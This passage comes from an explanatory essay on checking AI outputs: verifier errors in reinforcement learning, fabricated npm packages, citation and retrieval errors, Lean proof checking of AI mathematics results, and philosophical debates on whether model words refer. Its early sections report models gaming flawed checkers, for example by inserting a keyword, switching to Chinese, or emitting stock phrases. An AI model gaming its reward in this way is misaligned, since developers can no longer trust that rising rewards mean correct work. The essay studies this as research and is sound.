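A checker that accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of right ones has a $J$ of 0.7, so its rewards still favour right answers, though less strongly than a perfect checker's would. If $J$ is zero, the rewards contain no information about correctness, and if it is negative, they favour wrong answers.

Random mistakes in the rewards mostly slow learning down. In one experiment covered by Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, which makes $J$ only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, a mathematics test, against 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed when 30 per cent of the rewards were reversed.

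A checker's mistakes do much more damage when the model can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted responses containing a keyword. When the keyword was "python", final accuracy was 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a sound checker. When a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese. Zhao and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and it tended to approve stock phrases that introduce reasoning. After training, 94 per cent of the outputs were just "Thought Process:".

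Checkers in ordinary use sometimes reject correct outputs and sometimes accept wrong ones. Those that compare mathematical answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5 per cent were correct. One checker, however, accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, tend to accept too much, because a program can pass them and still fail on other inputs. On 28.5 per cent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

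Rising rewards can hide such errors. Suppose a checker accepts half of a model's answers and 10 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong, so 45 per cent of all answers are right. After more training, the checker accepts 60 per cent of answers, but 40 per cent of those are wrong. The average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, while the share of right answers has fallen to 36 per cent. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when training has this effect and prove that the training records alone are not enough to detect it.

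The proof compares two situations in which the checker gives the same verdicts, but all the accepted answers are right in one and some are wrong in the other. Training depends only on the verdicts, so it produces the same records in both, and no program that reads only those records can tell the situations apart, even with more data from the same checker. Developers can find the errors by auditing a sample of accepted answers, because an audit adds a second source of information about correctness. In an experiment with a language model, Moya and colleagues used such audits to reverse a fall in correctness.

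Higher scores after training are also weak evidence that a model has learned from the verdicts. When researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse with random rewards. One possible explanation, which researchers still dispute, is that Qwen's pretraining text contained the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem's text, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for 3.8 per cent.

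Some developers have tried to do without an outside checker by rewarding whichever answer the model gives most often. This can work for a time, even if the majority answer is usually wrong. In one study, only 37 per cent of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92 per cent of the rewards were, because wrong answers rarely match a wrong majority and so correctly receive no reward. In a longer run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within about 260 training steps, while the average reward kept rising because the model was learning to give the same answer more often, whether or not it was correct. When researchers also required the majority answer to pass a computer-checked proof, models did about as well as they did with a correct answer key.

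### Looking up a package

The simplest check in use is a lookup. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 270 programming requests, most of them impossible to satisfy as written. Twelve requests named packages that do not exist on npm, the public registry of JavaScript software, and the models fabricated an answer to these 94 per cent of the time. When asked how to use "dotenv-vault-lite", for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced an install command, a list of options and a security tip, and 15 of the other 16 models also treated the package as real.

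Since the invented names were in the requests, the figure measures how often models accept a false premise, not how often they invent packages on their own. The models were sometimes willing to refuse, declining 31 per cent of the 270 requests but only one of 1,547 similar requests that they could have met.

Models did much better when something about a request looked odd. They caught 86 per cent of misspelled names of real packages, but an invented name that is spelled correctly has no visible flaw. The wording of a request also affected the results, though it should not have. Models fabricated 64 per cent of the time when asked for internal documentation, compared with 43 per cent when the request came from someone learning the language.

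Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities, such as an algorithm that would violate a known limit. The smallest models fabricated answers to 84 per cent of those requests, and the largest to 32 per cent. For requests involving invented JavaScript and Rust packages, the rate fell only from 100 to 85 per cent. One likely reason is that models can learn from textbooks why some algorithms are impossible, but have no published list of nonexistent packages to learn from.

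A program could have looked up each name on npm to check whether the package existed, whatever the model's size. But this check doesn't show that a package is suitable or safe. MiniMax-M2.7 recommended "pywfm" for reading files from an oscilloscope, but the package with that name does something unrelated. Attackers can also register the names that models tend to invent, a practice called *slopsquatting*. The lookup then succeeds, and the user installs the attacker's code.

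A lookup also misses falsehoods outside the package names. In 18 per cent of the hallucinations about nonexistent software, the code would still run, because the model had only attached the invented name to ordinary code. Across all the hallucinations in the study, 43 per cent had code that would run, with the falsehood only in a comment, a name or the explanation. Running the program would not expose these unless a test covered the false claim.

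### Retrieval and citation

A registry lookup returns a yes or a no, but the evidence for most facts is in documents that someone has to find and read. A system that answers from retrieved documents typically works as follows:

1. A program turns the user's question into a search query.
2. A search engine returns passages that match the query.
3. The program adds those passages to the model's prompt.
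4. The model writes an answer and cites a passage for each claim.

Kalai and colleagues note that web search will leave some questions unanswerable, such as those about birthdays that nobody has listed. When a search finds nothing useful, the model should abstain, but the four steps don't prevent it from guessing.

The search may also find the wrong source, such as one that matches the words of the question but concerns a different person, or one that is no longer reliable. The medical researcher Weikuan Gu and his team asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. An article in the AI Incident Database reports that the answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. Checking that a cited paper exists would catch a fabricated citation but not a retracted paper.

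Finally, the model may misstate a good source. For example, an answer may claim that a drug reduced deaths and cite a passage reporting that it did not. The reader then sees a false claim beside a working link. A person or another program has to compare the claim with the passage to catch this error. A citation also doesn't show that the answer depends on the cited passage. One way to test this is to change a date in the passage and see whether the date in the answer changes too.

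Legal research tools were an early test of how much retrieval helps. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) examined products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that searched legal databases before answering. The tools hallucinated on between 17 and 33 per cent of queries, including answers that cited a source for something it did not support. GPT-4 without such a database hallucinated more often, so retrieval helped but left many errors. These results are a poor guide to the error rates of current products, but the package results from 2026 show that many newer models still need an external source to consult.

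### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematics has the strongest outside checkers, because people and models can write proofs in a form that a program checks step by step. Lean is the most popular such program among mathematicians (Taylor 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). New proofs can build on Mathlib, its large library of verified mathematics. Recent AI models can translate an ordinary proof into Lean, which has made formal checking practical for mathematicians who don't specialize in it.

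A Lean file contains a statement and a proof of it. Lean's core, the *kernel*, accepts the proof only if it establishes the statement under Lean's rules. Neither a persuasive explanation nor the author's reputation affects the result.

The kernel doesn't check whether the statement is the one that people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

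$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any attempted proof.

This slip would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the theorem. A slip that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the statement covered only numbers that are both greater and less than zero, it would be trivially true because no such numbers exist, and Lean would accept a short proof. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that found some statements that were trivially true in this way and others that were impossible to prove. They also describe a system that translated models' answers into formal statements and tried to prove them. Only 84.5 per cent of the answers it accepted were right, and the translation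 is a more likely source of the errors than the kernel.

Checking the statement can take a lot of work. Axiom, a company, has produced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem. Knowing what the code proves requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, called sporadic groups. It argues that the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would often make the theorem false, as zero did in the Fermat example. But the proof is weaker evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

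Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blog's author ran out of memory trying to compile it, and succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a soundness bug, which could let its kernel accept an invalid proof. The kernel should be fixed and rechecked when this happens, but for most results a misstated theorem is a more likely problem than a kernel bug.

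### The mathematics results of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

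About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn ones did. A complete formal proof rules out mistakes such as a sign error that breaks an argument. However, Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, on a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, the code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that it proved more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with verified code could easily have assumed that the code verified the main result.

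A paper without Lean code may still be correct, since some steps that are obvious to a person are laborious to formalise. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives an example from a well-known proof. One step is that a computer can quickly combine the results of several quick calculations. The author hadn't bothered to mention this step in an earlier account of the proof, but found it very complicated to state and prove in Lean.

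Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether one can set $n$ variables to true or false so that a long formula comes out true. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ greater than zero. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the new algorithm needs a number of steps that grows roughly as

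$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for any fixed $c$, and the hypothesis is false.

OpenAI released a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended result, so a person has to. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider read the statement and found that it does, as he reports in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. Anthropic released its own refutation, and researchers soon posted simpler proofs. A month later there was an elementary proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

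Szeider also worked out when the algorithm becomes faster than trying every combination. Even the version with the best bound only tries every combination when the input has fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store an input that large, so any test would have run only the old method. Confirming that the algorithm meets the bound therefore required a proof.

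Formal checking can establish a result that few people can follow. OpenAI has announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, have solutions that become infinite after a finite time. According to *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), the written proof is mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version leaves little doubt that the result is correct.

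### Tasks without a reliable checker

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Verifiable rewards are one likely cause, since developers can check proofs and numerical answers accurately, with little compute, millions of times. They have no such check for whether an essay is insightful or advice is wise.

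A single piece of work can involve both kinds of task. A program could check whether the proofs in OpenAI's October manuscripts were valid, but not whether they were clearly explained. Avigad and colleagues call the mathematics astonishing and most of the written accounts impenetrable. Yet poor explanation isn't necessarily a limit of current models. Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of one of the proofs and got one. The model that wrote the manuscripts may have had little training or instruction to write for readers.

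For open-ended tasks, developers often write a *rubric*, a list of things a good answer should contain. A language model then judges whether each item is present. This lets developers train models on medical advice or creative writing, but the judges are less reliable than a proof checker. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak judge of medical answers wrongly accepted 10.3 per cent of rubric items and wrongly rejected 6.8 per cent. During training, the share of newly credited items that did not deserve credit rose from 39 to 65 per cent, so a growing share of the model's new rewards came from the judge's mistakes.

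Model judges tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent judges would. Nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

Using a stronger judge removed the rise in undeserved credit but did not fix the problem with the rubric itself. Judges that compared the answers without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent of the prompts. The trained model had become better at meeting the rubric's criteria, but its answers had become worse in ways the rubric did not cover.

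## Do a model's words refer to things in the world?

Someone who uses a program to look up "dotenv-vault-lite" on npm assumes that the name stands for a package. People make similar assumptions in other factual checks, because a sentence can be false only if its words are about something. Anyone who calls a model's output false therefore assumes that its words refer to things, or at least that readers make them refer to things.

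Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate the difference between words that refer and marks that only look like words with an example adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Ants crawling through sand happen to leave a pattern that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved it. The ants are not wrong about anything, and if someone read their pattern as a sentence, the meaning would come from the reader.

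If models are like the ants, a hallucination is strictly just a string of characters that readers interpret as a false statement. It misleads readers whether or not the model's words refer to anything, so people should check a model's output about as carefully in either case. Whether the words refer matters more for explaining errors, because a system can misrepresent Peano only if something in it is about Peano.

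Miller argues in *Holding Large Language Models to Account* that using language requires being able to get it wrong, and that hallucinations show models meet this condition. But whether hallucinations are the model's own mistakes is the point in dispute, because a sceptic would say that the mistake exists only in the reader's interpretation.

Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer. Whether the model understands those words is a separate question, and confusing the two has caused some of the disagreement.

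### The dictionary and the octopus

The case against reference is older than language models. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could have meanings of their own, rather than meanings "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes him. This is the *symbol grounding problem*. Harnad compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. A learner who knows no language can look up one string of characters, find more strings, and look those up in turn, but no entry connects the characters to the things they stand for, such as a horse or a tree.

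Readers can use a dictionary because they already know some of its words. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), from Harnad's research group, examines how large that starting vocabulary has to be. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad puts it as low as 1,000 words. People learn these words directly, by interacting with things like apples or dogs and finding out when they have picked the wrong one. They can learn the rest from definitions. For example, a child who knows "horse" and "stripe" can learn "zebra" from one sentence.

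Harnad argues that a language model never learns the first 1,000 words, so definitions cannot help it. He says it "cheats" by recombining sentences from people who did learn them. He still accepts that a model's definition can teach a person a new word, because only the learner needs to know the words in the definition already. People can therefore learn from a model's output even if the words mean nothing to the model.

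In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and sends its own replies. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus's messages about coconuts do not mean anything, because it has had access only to the signals.

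Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked a question such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; final version 2026) that models now give plausible answers to such questions. They consider a stronger version of the story, in which the castaways might never notice that the octopus has taken over one side of the conversation. In that version, good answers are not evidence of reference, and the argument rests on the intuition that signals learned without access to the world cannot be about it.

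### Names with a history

One reply is that a word can refer to something its user has never encountered. Suppose Luke reads the line "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" and repeats it in a message, knowing nothing else about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Gödel actually proved this. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. But the message is false, so something other than Luke's beliefs must connect the name to Peano.

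The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name is connected to its bearer by history. People give someone a name, others pick it up from them, and it spreads "from link to link as if by a chain" (quoted in Cappelen and Dever 2024, *Making AI Intelligible*). Luke's use of the name goes back to Peano through the line he read.

Putnam made a similar point about general words. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid that people call "water" looks and behaves like ours but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about "water", but their words would have referred to different liquids. Speakers can also rely on experts to settle what a word refers to, so someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false by calling an elm a beech.

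Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to models. Suppose a model learns from the same line that Luke read and then produces the same false sentence. The line came from a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano, so the model did not learn from mere shapes. (By the same reasoning, the signals that the octopus intercepts come from people who have handled coconuts.)

The question is then whether the model belongs to that community. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to settle this, but they think models look more like Luke than like the ants, because they use words in ordinary ways. Some philosophers also require a speaker to draw ordinary inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". This should not be especially hard for models, since connections between words are what they learn best. The philosopher Steffen Koch goes further and argues, according to *Beyond Hooking Onto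 the World* (2026), that model-generated text can inherit the reference of proper names from the training data.

Copying words may be enough for the copies to refer to things. A photocopy of a letter about Shakespeare still refers to Shakespeare because its marks are copied from marks that do. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that the output of a program that predicts each word from the previous thousand refers in the same derivative way, since the program copies passages. They extend the argument to a program that draws single words from its data, because each word is also a copy. If such a program output "Peano", the word could refer to Peano even though it was not part of a sentence.

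### Does reference require an intention?

Kripke added the condition that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they got it from. If models have no intentions, they can't meet this condition, and their use of a name doesn't inherit its reference from earlier speakers.

Mandelkern and Linzen reject one version of this objection, which requires speakers to intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs. Luke intends to talk about whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, yet he still refers to Peano. Luke does meet Kripke's weaker condition, but it is less clear whether a model can.

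In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give a more general argument that what speakers say depends on their intentions. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". But everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they naturally take her to mean the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false. If so, her intention, rather than the most reasonable interpretation of her words, determines what she said.

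They find the same problem in many other words. In "There is something in the boot", the word "boot" may mean footwear or the back of a car, depending on the speaker's variety of English. "Malik is quite tall" may be true if the speaker is comparing Malik with other five-year-olds, and false if the comparison is with people in general. They argue that when a model produces these sentences, no intention determines which meaning applies, so the output has no meaning.

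This conclusion is stronger than the examples support. The word "bat", produced without an intention, could still be ambiguous rather than meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that marks have no meaning in themselves, and that an intention is needed even to determine which language's conventions apply. But a model's training text and the current conversation might determine that instead.

They also allow that a speaker can sometimes defer to someone else. If Sita overhears the remark about the bat and repeats it without knowing which kind the speaker meant, her report refers to the same kind. A model might defer in this way routinely. But it has usually learned a word from many people who meant different things by it, so something has to determine whose use it is continuing.

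The model's internal activity could help determine what its words refer to, as Sita's intention does for hers. Models represent a word differently in different contexts, so "bat" in a passage about caves produces different activity from "bat" in a passage about cricket, and this affects the words that follow. But the activity would first have to be about animals or cricket bats itself, and we would need to explain how it could be.

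### Reference from the designers

The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* looks to the people who build a system for the intention that the system lacks. Its writer, Samuel, shares an email account with his son, who is also called Samuel. Their bank's computer sends messages headed "Message for SAMUEL", and each one refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either man. The name refers because a customer once filled in a form and the bank set up a system to use that information. Similarly, a thermostat displays a true sentence, "The temperature is 70.3 F", because its makers designed it to.

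The essay rejects Koch's view that models inherit names from their training text. It compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, a task for which the philosophers' meaning is irrelevant. It argues that a model's output can still be true or false because the designers built the model to give true answers. The comparison with counting is somewhat unfair, since a model also uses the words, and a process can preserve reference without registering what anyone meant, as a photocopier does.

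The designers' purpose also doesn't settle what each name refers to. The bank's system has a record that connects each message to one customer, but an instruction to give true answers doesn't connect each of the millions of names a model uses to one thing. The essay suggests that the model treats a name roughly as a bundle of descriptions. That works for Aristotle, because the training text contains a lot about him and most of it is right. It fails for a name that appears only in one mistaken sentence. If "Peano" meant "the person who proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the model's sentence would be about Gödel and would be true. A theory of reference shouldn't turn errors into truths in this way, so what a name refers to probably depends on the name's history as well as the designers' purpose.

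### What a model's internal states are for

Coelho Mollo and Millière begin with the model's internal states. A model represents each token as a *vector*, a long list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The *vector grounding problem* is whether these vectors are about anything in the world, or whether only readers connect them to it. Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "grounding" for at least five different things:

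| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | "Dog" and dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word and representations from the senses or movement | "Dog" and an image of a dog |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog" and "pet" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of a word | Two people checking that they mean the same animal |
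| Epistemic | A word and stored information | "Dog" and a database entry about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. If the word "dog" is connected to an image of a dog, for instance, something must still make the image about dogs.

This doesn't quite answer Harnad. *Vector Grounding?* (Harnad, 2023), a reply to the first version of the paper, describes grounding as the ability to recognise and handle the things themselves, such as apples rather than images of apples. But Harnad asks what it would take for words to mean something *to* the model, while Coelho Mollo and Millière ask only whether the model's states are about anything. They point out that cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding what an edge is.

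Their account comes from *teleosemantics*, a family of theories that explain what a state represents partly by what the state is for. It has two conditions:

1. **Information.** The state carries information about something through a chain of causes, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system uses that information.
2. **Selection.** Evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carried that information. Carrying it is then the state's function, just as pumping blood is the function of the heart.

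The second condition makes error possible. Cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent the scene when an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge. If they had no function, firing there would not be an error.

The first condition is the easier one for models to meet. People write about the world after dealing with it, so their text carries information about it. Models get this information indirectly, but most people who talk about enriched uranium also learned about it indirectly.

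Coelho Mollo and Millière give two arguments that language models can meet the second condition. The first is that if raters judge answers only by factual accuracy, post-training on their ratings strengthens internal states that help the model get facts right, so those states acquire the function of carrying information about the facts. This argument applies only where the ratings reward accuracy. Real raters also reward agreement and confidence, and a state that training kept because it helped the model agree with users would have a different function.

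Their more tentative argument concerns pretraining. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by representing the situation than by memorising the sentences. The clearest evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict moves in records of the board game Othello. Researchers found that its internal activity encoded whether each square was empty or held a piece belonging to the current player or the opponent. When they edited that activity to change a piece from the opponent's to the current player's, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, which shows that the model used this information to predict moves.

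Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that Othello is an unusually favourable case. Its rules are fixed and the list of moves determines the whole board, whereas a sentence about Peano doesn't determine which books he wrote. They also cite evidence that language models have internal representations of the people and things a text is about, and that these affect the output. They expect prediction alone to produce states about the world only in limited areas when models are trained on ordinary text.

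Two identical models can differ in what they represent, because the second condition concerns history. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model whose random starting values happen to match those of a fully trained model. It would produce the same sentences, but its states would have no functions and would represent nothing. The result is odd, though it matches the judgement that the ants and Luke differ despite producing the same sentence. The result also means that no test of a model's answers could show whether its states refer.

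The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model's states are about anything, since it is not what makes models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states represent the world are separate questions. Many simple animals have states that represent the world, and a system could produce impressive output without having any.

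### Images and bodies

On this account, neither a camera nor a robot body is sufficient for a model's words to refer to things in the world. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, gains nothing in training from representing the world beyond what the matching requires. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps that the robot can carry out. The developers did not train the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so the body added nothing to what the model's states represent. If a model trained only on text can meet both conditions, images and bodies are not necessary either.

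Images and movements can help connect a model's words to the world when training uses them. Newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, are trained on images, language and movements together, and the training keeps some internal states because they lead to successful actions. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière call these models the most interesting recent cases. They also suggest that a model's states may represent features of the world that don't correspond to any human concept. If so, a state could represent something real that differs from what the model's word means in English.

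### Does the connection belong only to the raters?

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that teleosemantics works for animals but not for language models. A frog has cells that fire when a fly crosses its view. The world itself selected for these cells, because frogs whose cells responded to shadows instead of flies went hungry. Training selects for acceptable text. Raters may care about facts, but they compare the text with their own beliefs, and only a score reaches the model. Cojocariu concludes that the connection to the world remains with the raters.

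The frog's cells also respond to the fly while it is there, and stop when it goes. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's states about fire, but no fire affects those states now. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars. The settlers soon change how they use "outside", because there is no air to breathe there, but the model still recommends stepping outside for some fresh air.

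The Mars example shows a failure to track the facts, which is different from a failure to refer. A letter from a relative on Earth might contain the same bad advice, and its words would still refer. Requiring a present connection would also mean that much of what people say doesn't refer. Peano died in 1932, so he can no longer do anything that would affect Luke's beliefs. Cojocariu could answer that Luke has encountered other people and things, and that his language builds on those encounters. That answer, which is close to Harnad's position, may be right about what understanding requires, but it doesn't show that the word "Peano" fails to refer when a model uses it.

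Cojocariu also says that a photograph of a cat doesn't refer to the cat, even though it resembles the cat and was caused by it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they don't think resemblance and a cause are enough for reference. They and Cojocariu disagree about whether selection by raters can supply what else is needed.

Cojocariu is partly right here, because a model trained on ratings learns to satisfy the raters, whether or not they are correct. But a standard set by someone else can still be about the world. A sniffer dog learns to detect explosives because its handler rewards it, and its alerts are about explosives even though it has no interest in them. The dog can smell the explosives, so the example answers only the point about borrowed standards. Verifiable rewards, such as those for code that passes its tests, don't depend on a rater's opinion of the answer.

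The objection shows that a model trained on text lacks the direct contact with things that a frog has, but not that reference requires such contact.

### Are relations between words enough?

In *Language Models Model Language*, Borchmann (2025) thinks the demand for grounding is misguided. Following the linguist Witold Mańczak, Borchmann argues that most words get their meaning from their relations to other words. To use "justice" correctly, a model has to master the word's connections to "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of other words. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists. Some words cannot be defined without going in a circle, and Mańczak proposed taking their meaning as given, like axioms in mathematics.

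This view is plausible for some words. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the meaning of "and" may consist entirely of the inferences it permits. The view is less plausible for "water". Before anyone knew chemistry, people on Earth and Twin Earth could have written the same sentences, so the relations between their words would have been identical, but "water" would still have referred to a different liquid on each planet.

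Relations between words also don't distinguish a true statement from a popular mistake. For example, the false claim that humans use only ten per cent of their brains fits well with much of what people write. Borchmann proposes to judge a model by whether it has mastered the relations within its text, but this tests linguistic convention more than fact. Mańczak took as given the meanings of the same words that Harnad says people must learn from the world, so it remains an open question whether a model's words refer to things in the world.

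### A real author and an invented book

Suppose a model writes that Peano published a novel called *The Postman's Axioms* in 1911, a title made up for this example. If the causal account is right, "Peano" refers to Peano, because the name in the training text goes back to him. The title doesn't refer to anything, because nobody ever gave it to a book by Peano, even though its separate words have long histories.

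The sentence is false, and because it refers to Peano, a reader has to check it against what Peano published, not what Gödel published. If the model adds a second sentence saying that the novel is set in Turin, there is no novel for it to describe, and philosophers disagree about whether such a sentence is false or neither true nor false. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, neither sentence means anything, but a reader who trusts the first one still forms a false belief about Peano.

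Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a model prone to hallucination can still have states that are about the world. To be about something, a state needs the function of carrying information about it, but it can have that function without always performing it well. In the Peano case, the model might have produced the same title whatever Peano had written. Its output would then refer to him without tracking his publications.

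The different wrong titles that three models gave for Adam Kalai's dissertation are a real case of this kind. The answers contradict one another only because they are all about the same dissertation. Closer contact with an author would not rule out such mistakes, since a student who attended Peano's lectures could refer to him and still credit him with a made-up novel.

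## Can past use settle which output is correct?

History may connect the name "Peano" to one man, but a word like "plus" applies to infinitely many pairs of numbers, most of which nobody has ever added. People learn the word from a limited number of examples, and a model learns it from a limited amount of text. The *rule-following problem* is whether those examples or that text can determine the right answer in a new case.

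### The pupil and the sceptic

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a pupil who is learning to write number series and has passed tests on numbers up to 1000. Told to go on adding 2 beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When his teacher objects, he says he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples would not help, because they also fit what he took the order to mean, which was to add 2 up to 1000, 4 from there to 2000, and larger numbers after that.

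The teacher can reply that she meant him to write 1002 after 1000. But she may not have thought of that step when she gave the order, and she can't have thought of every later one. She could explain the order in other words, but the pupil might misunderstand those too. Whatever he writes seems to agree with the order on one interpretation and conflict with it on another, so the order doesn't seem to settle what he should write.

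Saul Kripke turned this paradox into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, *quus*:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

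All her earlier answers fit both plus and quus. Both give 50 for 20 and 30, for example. But quus gives 5 for 68 and 57, so if she meant quus all along, she should now answer 5.

The sceptic accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that "125" has to be correct in two senses. It is correct in arithmetic because it is the sum, but it is the correct reply to the question only if "plus" means addition, which the sceptic disputes. The sceptic also grants that the speaker perfectly remembers everything she has said and thought. Kripke considered it wild and no doubt false to suggest that she meant something other than addition, but if the suggestion is false, some fact about her should make it false.

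That fact must make it true that she meant plus and not quus, and must show why she ought to answer 125, not just why she does.

A rule she keeps in mind does not meet the first demand. Perhaps she learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic can then say that by "count" she meant *quount*, which gives the same result as counting unless one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles, when it gives 5. The sceptic can reply in the same way to any further rule she cites to explain "count".

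### What someone would answer

A natural response is to consider what she would say as well as what she has said. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if dropped. Similarly, she may mean addition because she is disposed to give the sum when asked, even for numbers she has never added. She would answer 125, which rules out quus as first defined.

But her dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers. Everything she is disposed to say then fits both operations.

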